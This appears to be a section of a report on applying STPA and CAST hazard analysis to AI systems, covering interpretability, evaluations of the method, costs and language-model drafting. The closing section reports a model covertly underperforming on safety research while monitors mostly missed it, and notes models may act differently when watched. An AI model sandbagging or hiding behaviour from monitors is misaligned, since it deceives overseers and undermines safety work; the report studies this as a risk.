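Training data are evidence of what the model could have learned about how the process changes, such as how quickly a person who is snoring and unresponsive may die. Barrett and colleagues define an AI controller's process model as its understanding of the controlled process from pre-training, post-training or fine-tuning. They analyse only human controllers, so they don't show how an analyst would examine that understanding. A training set with no Portuguese calls about snoring would strongly suggest a gap in it, but a model can learn from related examples and can fail to learn from examples in its training set.

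Interpretability research, which tries to determine what the numbers inside a network represent, could provide more direct evidence. Researchers might train a simple classifier to detect possible cardiac arrest from the ranking model's internal activity. If the classifier worked on the English version of the father's call but not the Portuguese version, the analyst would suspect a flawed process model. If it worked on both, the problem would more likely be in how the model turns that information into a ranking, which STPA would call the control algorithm. The researchers would also have to change the internal signal and see whether the ranking changed, since a network can contain information that doesn't affect its output.

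*From Black-Box to White-Box* (2025) describes another possible tool, based on the control theory engineers use for physical systems. The tool treats the activity of a network's hidden units as a state and approximates the network's behaviour around one input. It calculates which patterns of internal activity the input can strongly influence and which strongly affect the output. For the father's call, this could help the analyst find the patterns that mattered most to his ranking. But the patterns have no labels, so someone would still have to work out whether any represented breathing. The approximation also might not hold for the next call. The method is for feedforward networks, in which information passes in one direction, and the paper leaves its extension to large language models to future research.

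Searches found no STPA study from 2025 or 2026 that reports using interpretability to fill in a process model. Senczyszyn and colleagues come closest, with a method that includes grouping situations in which the policy has similar internal activity and using interpretability techniques to find critical decision points. For the drone, however, they report only the mission phases, flight paths and success rates.

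Researchers could try this on the drone by checking whether the policy's internal activity contained an accurate distance to the tree on flights when the drone turned too late. If it did, the developers should look first at the reward, which may have made late turns worthwhile. Otherwise, they should look at the laser sensor and the range of obstacles in training.

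## What the analyses caught, what they missed, and how good the evidence is

Analysts can seldom read a model's reasons from its parameters, so most of what they found with STPA and CAST concerns the people and software around the model. Some of these findings are much better established than others:

| What analysts found | Example | How well established |
|---|---|---|
| Missing feedback | A remote pilot's display could show "autonomy mode" when the trained agent was not in control | Found on a real aircraft |
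| A duty without an owner | Nobody is named as able to restrict a frontier AI model already in use | A gap in public documents, which a company may have filled privately |
| Delay | A reviewer must wait for approval before stopping a coding agent | Imagined, though published figures include a 30-minute wait for human review |
| Responsibility for a choice | Engineers chose cost as the label for a medical risk score, and administrators approved the model | Good evidence for the choice of label, little for the reasons |

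All four of these faults could also occur in systems without machine learning. A factory, for example, could have nobody on duty with the authority to stop a pump. But a team that tested only the model's accuracy would miss all four, and an organisation can fix them without understanding the network.

Analysts had less success finding causes inside the model, and they produced few estimates of likelihood. STPA considers the worst case, so a team can't tell from the resulting list whether a fault will occur every week or never. The drone tests produced failure rates, but only for the winds and obstacles in the simulator.

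An STPA has no natural stopping point. Its four types of unsafe control action cover every way a control action can be unsafe, but the method has no complete list of the contexts to check, so an analyst who has listed 22 unsafe control actions can't tell whether three more remain or 300.

An analyst can identify a dangerous action without foreseeing the events that lead to it, as with the robotaxi's command to pull over. But the analysis covers only the actions the analyst listed, and a model that gains a new ability afterward may do something nobody considered.

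### A comparison with students

Supporters of STPA say it finds more than older methods, and some experimental evidence supports this. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups. Each group used STPA, FMEA and fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident to the combinations of causes that could produce it. They applied a different method to each of three systems: a train door controller, anti-lock brakes and a system that warns pilots of possible collisions. For each method, the groups had two hours of training and two hours of work, and they ended each session by agreeing on a list of software safety requirements.

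| Method | Average share of all requirements reported | Average share of requirement types | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44.3% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 32.6% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree analysis | 23.1% | 40% | 88 minutes |

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first measure recall, which usually means the share of real problems found. Here the three figures add up to 100%, as they would if the researchers had combined the lists and calculated each method's share. The measure therefore shows which method produced the longest lists. It can't show how many dangers all three groups missed, and it may count a requirement twice if two groups found it.

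There were only nine lists, three for each method, so the small gap between STPA and FMEA in types of requirement could easily be due to chance. STPA took the longest, and its average time was so close to the two-hour limit that some groups may have had to stop early. Even so, the groups produced roughly 10% more requirements per minute with STPA than with FMEA.

All three systems follow rules that engineers wrote, and the students received documents describing how each one works. The result gives some reason to use STPA to list what a system with a learned component must not do. It gives no evidence on whether STPA helps explain why a trained network would do those things, which analysts of learned systems have found hardest.

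### Aviation regulators try STPA

The largest evaluation by practitioners comes from aviation. *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes a project for the FAA, which released a corrected version of the report in May 2025. About 20 specialists from the FAA, NASA, the United Nations' aviation agency, and the European and Brazilian aviation authorities learned STPA and applied it to real systems that had already been through the standard safety assessments. The organisers then told the specialists about safety problems that had emerged in operation, and the specialists compared these with the results of STPA and the standard assessments.

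The specialists reported finding flaws that professional teams had overlooked. All who answered thought STPA was better than current practice at identifying assumptions about automation and human behaviour. Most thought it would more reliably catch the problems of the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed, in 2018 and 2019. At least two-thirds agreed on every question. About 70 FAA staff in three earlier classes had also been favourable.

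Keeping the operational problems secret until the end was a good way to test the method. But the report mainly gives the specialists' opinions, and omits how many of the secret problems they had anticipated and how many of their warnings were unfounded. No comparison group re-examined the same systems with another method, so a fresh look by different people may have been enough to reveal some of the new flaws. The question about the 737 MAX is especially open to hindsight bias, since everyone knew what had gone wrong.

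Thomas and Van Houdt acknowledge that the project did not cover a full certification and that the answers are not the agencies' official positions. Thomas co-developed STPA, so an evaluation by someone with no stake in the method would be more convincing.

The specialists expected STPA to help with increasingly autonomous aircraft, but the report does not identify a learned component in any system they analysed. They saw an advantage in STPA because it doesn't need historical failure rates, which new technology lacks. This argument also applies to learned systems, which can face the same lack of data each time they are retrained, because the old policy's failure record may not apply to the new one.

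The report also summarises 60 earlier uses of STPA in aviation, nearly all of them favourable. Most come from workshops on STAMP, where people who tried the method and gave up are unlikely to present. The design of some comparisons also favours STPA. In one, a team using a standard aviation method missed 55% of the dangerous coordination failures that another team had found with STPA in four categories. The comparison counted only failures found with STPA, so the other method could at best have matched it.

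### Two engineers at Google

Google's evidence comes from its own incidents. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* cites Falzone and Thomas (2021), who described a pilot in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. They found defects and concluded that doing the analysis earlier "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents".

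That is a good result for a modest amount of work, if the judgement is right. But it is a judgement about what would have happened, and it is convincing only if the engineers did not use their knowledge of the incidents to find the defects. The pilot also made no comparison with another method, and Thomas, STPA's co-developer, again co-wrote the account.

Google's *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* describes a first class for 40 employees in 2021 and the later development of the company's own course. USENIX's *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (2024) reports that the company's reliability engineers have adopted STAMP, using STPA to find hazards and CAST to investigate incidents. Google presumably finds these methods useful, since it continues to use them, but this doesn't show that another method would have found fewer problems.

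For an AI company, the pilot is most relevant to the infrastructure around a model, such as access controls, deployment software and monitoring. Engineers can usually trace a defect there to code, a setting or a procedure and correct it, which they can't do when a model gives bad advice.

### Checking the lists against later incidents

A stronger test is to write down the hazards first and then see what goes wrong. Thomas and Van Houdt describe something close to this. In 2014, engineers used STPA on an aircraft engine control system that had already passed the standard assessments and flown for two years. They found a potentially catastrophic scenario and 30 other causes of unsafe behaviour. Other control systems with the same intended functions later entered service without an STPA, and twice such a system unexpectedly shut down both of an aircraft's engines. According to the report, the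 causes matched those in the earlier analysis, and the changes made after the second shutdown matched that analysis's recommendations.

The analysis came years before the shutdowns, so hindsight can't have shaped it. However, the engineers had analysed a similar system rather than the ones that failed, and the account of how their findings matched the shutdowns relies on a 2023 workshop presentation by Thomas. In another study he presented, separate teams of professionals applied STPA, FMEA and fault trees to a cooling system without knowing about its real accidents, and only STPA revealed the design flaws behind those accidents.

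The analyses of image generators, medical models, the emergency brake and the coding agent include no comparison of this kind. The closest equivalent is the war game in which Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham's team had anticipated 10 of the 21 attacks on an agent supervising drones. People invented those attacks, so the exercise measures how well one team foresaw another team's ideas. Still, the other AI studies don't count what their analysts missed, and this one does.

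Researchers could now run such a check on the image generators, since the STPA dates from 2023 and the products have been widely used since. One person, without seeing the STPA, would describe the unsafe control action behind each reported incident, and another would look for it on the STPA's list. The second person would need strict rules for what counts as a match, because an entry such as "provides an inappropriate threshold" fits almost any filter failure. Listed actions that never occurred would be harder to score, since the developers may have prevented them.

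### When analysts disagree

Two competent analysts may produce different lists for the same system, because they have to choose the losses, the boundary, the control actions and the contexts, and each choice affects what they find later. Thomas and Van Houdt report that practitioners with standard training consistently found the main flaws in the engine control system. Consistency may be harder with an AI product, where analysts can disagree about whether a blurry picture is a loss or whether an alarm is a control action.

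Disagreement can be useful, because it gives a rough idea of how much everyone has missed. Suppose one analyst lists 20 unsafe control actions and another lists 25, and 10 appear on both lists. The second analyst found half of the first analyst's entries, so the second list may contain about half of everything there is to find:

20 × 25 / 10 = 50

The two lists contain 35 different entries, which leaves about 15 undiscovered. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. It assumes that the analysts work independently and that every entry is equally easy to find. But both analysts will probably find the obvious entries, so the number missing is likely to be higher. Most of the published AI analyses had one lead analyst or one team, so even this rough estimate can't be made for them.

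### A badly executed STPA

Sometimes an analysis goes wrong because the team doesn't really carry out the method. *Quality Control for Real-World STPA* (Thomas and Young, 2026) describes an audit of a government project that had spent several years applying STPA to an important information system without getting the results its sponsor expected. Thomas and Young compared the project with J3307, a standard for STPA that the engineering body SAE published in March 2025. The standard sets out the steps and evidence needed to claim a compliant STPA, and customers can cite it in contracts.

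The auditors scored each of 70 items from 0, meaning not addressed, to 3, meaning fully addressed:

| Score | Number of items |
|---|---|
| 0 | 57 |
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 |
| Not applicable | 2 |

The team was talented and used STPA's vocabulary, but skipped most of the required activities. Thomas and Young blame the lack of an experienced facilitator, formal training and a plan for the work. They note in the team's defence that the standard did not exist before March 2025.

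One project can't show how common this is. Thomas and Young also have a reason to blame the execution, since Thomas co-developed STPA and Young created its security version. If supporters blame every disappointing result on poor execution, no result can count against the method. Auditors could avoid this by scoring each project's execution before anyone knows how useful its findings are. If the findings of high-scoring projects were no more useful than those of low-scoring ones, the method itself would be in doubt.

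An audit of the AI studies would also find gaps. Some of their unsafe control actions have no usable context, and PHASE leaves out the safety requirements that engineers are supposed to build and test. But a high audit score would not prove that a team had found the important hazards, because the team could complete every required table and still leave out the people an image generator depicts.

Anyone looking for hazards has to judge what matters and what could happen. The best defence of STPA against the charge of subjectivity is that it makes analysts write these judgements down, so a critic can point to the one that seems wrong. For example, readers can see that Carlucci and colleagues' published diagram of the AI company has no controller who approves code changes. If the paper had said only that the agent was adequately supervised, the omission would have been much harder to find.

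This defence is sound within limits. Outsiders can check an analysis only if the company releases it, and neither the analysts nor the auditors can check for a danger that none of them has thought of.

### What an analysis costs

The time needed depends heavily on the scope. *STPA for program management* (2025) describes an analysis of a programme that selects material for teaching staff about generative AI. Two facilitators and the programme's owner met for about an hour a week over four months. It is at the small end of what practitioners have reported:

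| Analysis | Reported effort |
|---|---|
| One stage of an image generator's development or use | 10 to 12 hours for the lead author |
| The generative-AI training programme | About 50 hours in total |
| An AI-flown aircraft before its flight test | About one to two weeks |
| Google's reliability pilot | Two engineers, part-time for five months |

The figure for the aircraft comes from Thomas and Young, who present it as an example of a well-run project. These efforts produced different things, so comparing them by hours per hazard would not be very useful.

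Finding people with the expertise to run STPA may be harder than finding the time for it. Thomas and Van Houdt say that a facilitator typically needs years of experience leading large STPA projects, and that reading about the method is not enough to learn it. The aerospace company L3Harris told a workshop that STPA found relevant hazards six times faster than standard techniques, but that training people without expert instructors was hard. The Stuttgart students, who were beginners, were only slightly faster with STPA than with FMEA.

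A team may have to revise its analysis whenever it retrains a machine learning model, changes the model's tools or gives the model more autonomy. A company that updates an agent every few weeks can't spend five months on each analysis, so it would have to work out which parts of the previous analysis are still valid.

### Using language models to do the analysis

Language models can draft much of an STPA in minutes, so researchers hope they will reduce the work involved. An early test, *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), used ChatGPT to analyse an automatic emergency brake and a system for managing electricity demand, and compared the results with published analyses by human experts. ChatGPT was not reliable enough to work alone, but experts who worked with it through repeated exchanges could do better than experts alone. Instructions tailored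 to STPA made the answers more relevant but less comprehensive.

Qi and colleagues concentrated on unsafe control actions and left out causes and safety requirements, partly because the published analysis of the brake had done the same. Their test therefore did not cover step four. The models have also improved greatly since 2023, so the test results are a poor guide to what a model can now do without help.

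*An LLM-Integrated Framework* did include causes. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), people rated a model's output for the aircraft-brake example in the STPA Handbook:

| Rating | Unsafe control actions | Loss scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and useful | 39 | 49 |
| Correct but useless | 6 | 1 |
| Incorrect | 5 | 0 |

These ratings look generous. The first loss scenario is an autopilot malfunction in flight that brings the aircraft too close to another, and the second is a structural failure of a wing. Neither explains why a brake controller would send an unsafe command, yet the raters must have accepted at least one of them as correct and useful. The example is also a weak test of whether a model can analyse something new, because the Handbook is public and the model may have learned from it.

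Language models can easily produce more hazards than people can use. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, published in February 2025, Hong, Timperley and Kästner used GPT-4o to analyse the trail-recommending chatbot. From 20 stakeholders and 145 losses, the model produced 1,159 hazards in a few minutes for less than $2. With human supervision, it then merged these into 50. The researchers designed controllers for three of the 50 and examined one control action in the resulting system.

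Hong, Timperley and Kästner say that they would not have thought of some of the hazards themselves, such as recommending a trail in an ecologically sensitive area. Others are less useful. For example, "System lacks a centralized dashboard" names a missing solution, not a dangerous state. The $2 cost also leaves out the researchers' time, and choosing three hazards from 50 took the kind of judgement that makes an STPA expensive. The researchers warn that developers without safety training may rely too much on the model and do a more superficial analysis.

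The results also depend on the model used. Tetteh and colleagues ran their drafting tool with five models on an emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone's landing controller. GPT-4o averaged 45 unsafe control actions per system, and Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 183. The tool doesn't let a model skip a slot, so the models must have drawn different control structures or marked different numbers of slots as not applicable. Nobody checked how many of the extra entries described real dangers.

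When the researchers reran four of the models with different random seeds, each model's total usually changed little. A team that runs one model three times could therefore mistake the model's consistency for agreement between three analysts. Comparing several models would be better, though models trained on similar texts may still miss the same things.

Chen and Fleming (2026), in *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document*, measured one kind of omission directly. They asked models to list the components of control systems, such as sensors and actuators, described in 100 patents. With a single request, the models found 65.6% of the components on average. Combining the answers to four differently worded requests raised this to 92.1%.

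Their theory is that omissions fall exponentially as independent requests accumulate. If each request found any given component with probability 0.656, regardless of what the others found, four requests would find:

1 − (1 − 0.656)<sup>4</sup> ≈ 98.6%

The measured figure is lower, so the requests tended to miss the same components. Chen and Fleming attribute the levelling-off to ambiguous language in the documents.

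The method also assumes that the document contains everything relevant. This is reasonable for listing the sensors in a patent, but many of the best findings in the AI cases were about things that were missing, such as a measurement nobody took or a duty nobody held. A model can suggest such gaps, and may do it well, but a test on listed components doesn't measure that ability.

All of these tests used models that newer ones have since overtaken, so current tools probably make fewer errors, but people still have to check the output. For now, it is sensible to use a language model to draft the long tables and to challenge a list that people have already written, while someone who knows the system decides which entries are real. The company should be especially careful if it uses a model to analyse an agent built on the same model, because both may miss the same danger.

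### When a model adapts to its overseers

STPA allows for feedback that is missing, late or wrong, but an AI model, unlike a wheel-speed sensor, might behave differently because someone is checking it. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it, and that the company's monitors had mostly missed this. An analyst can list such behaviour as a loss scenario, but reassuring feedback can't rule it out if the model's behaviour depends on who is watching. The company then needs evidence that is outside the model's influence, and limits on the model's actions that hold even when the feedback is misleading.
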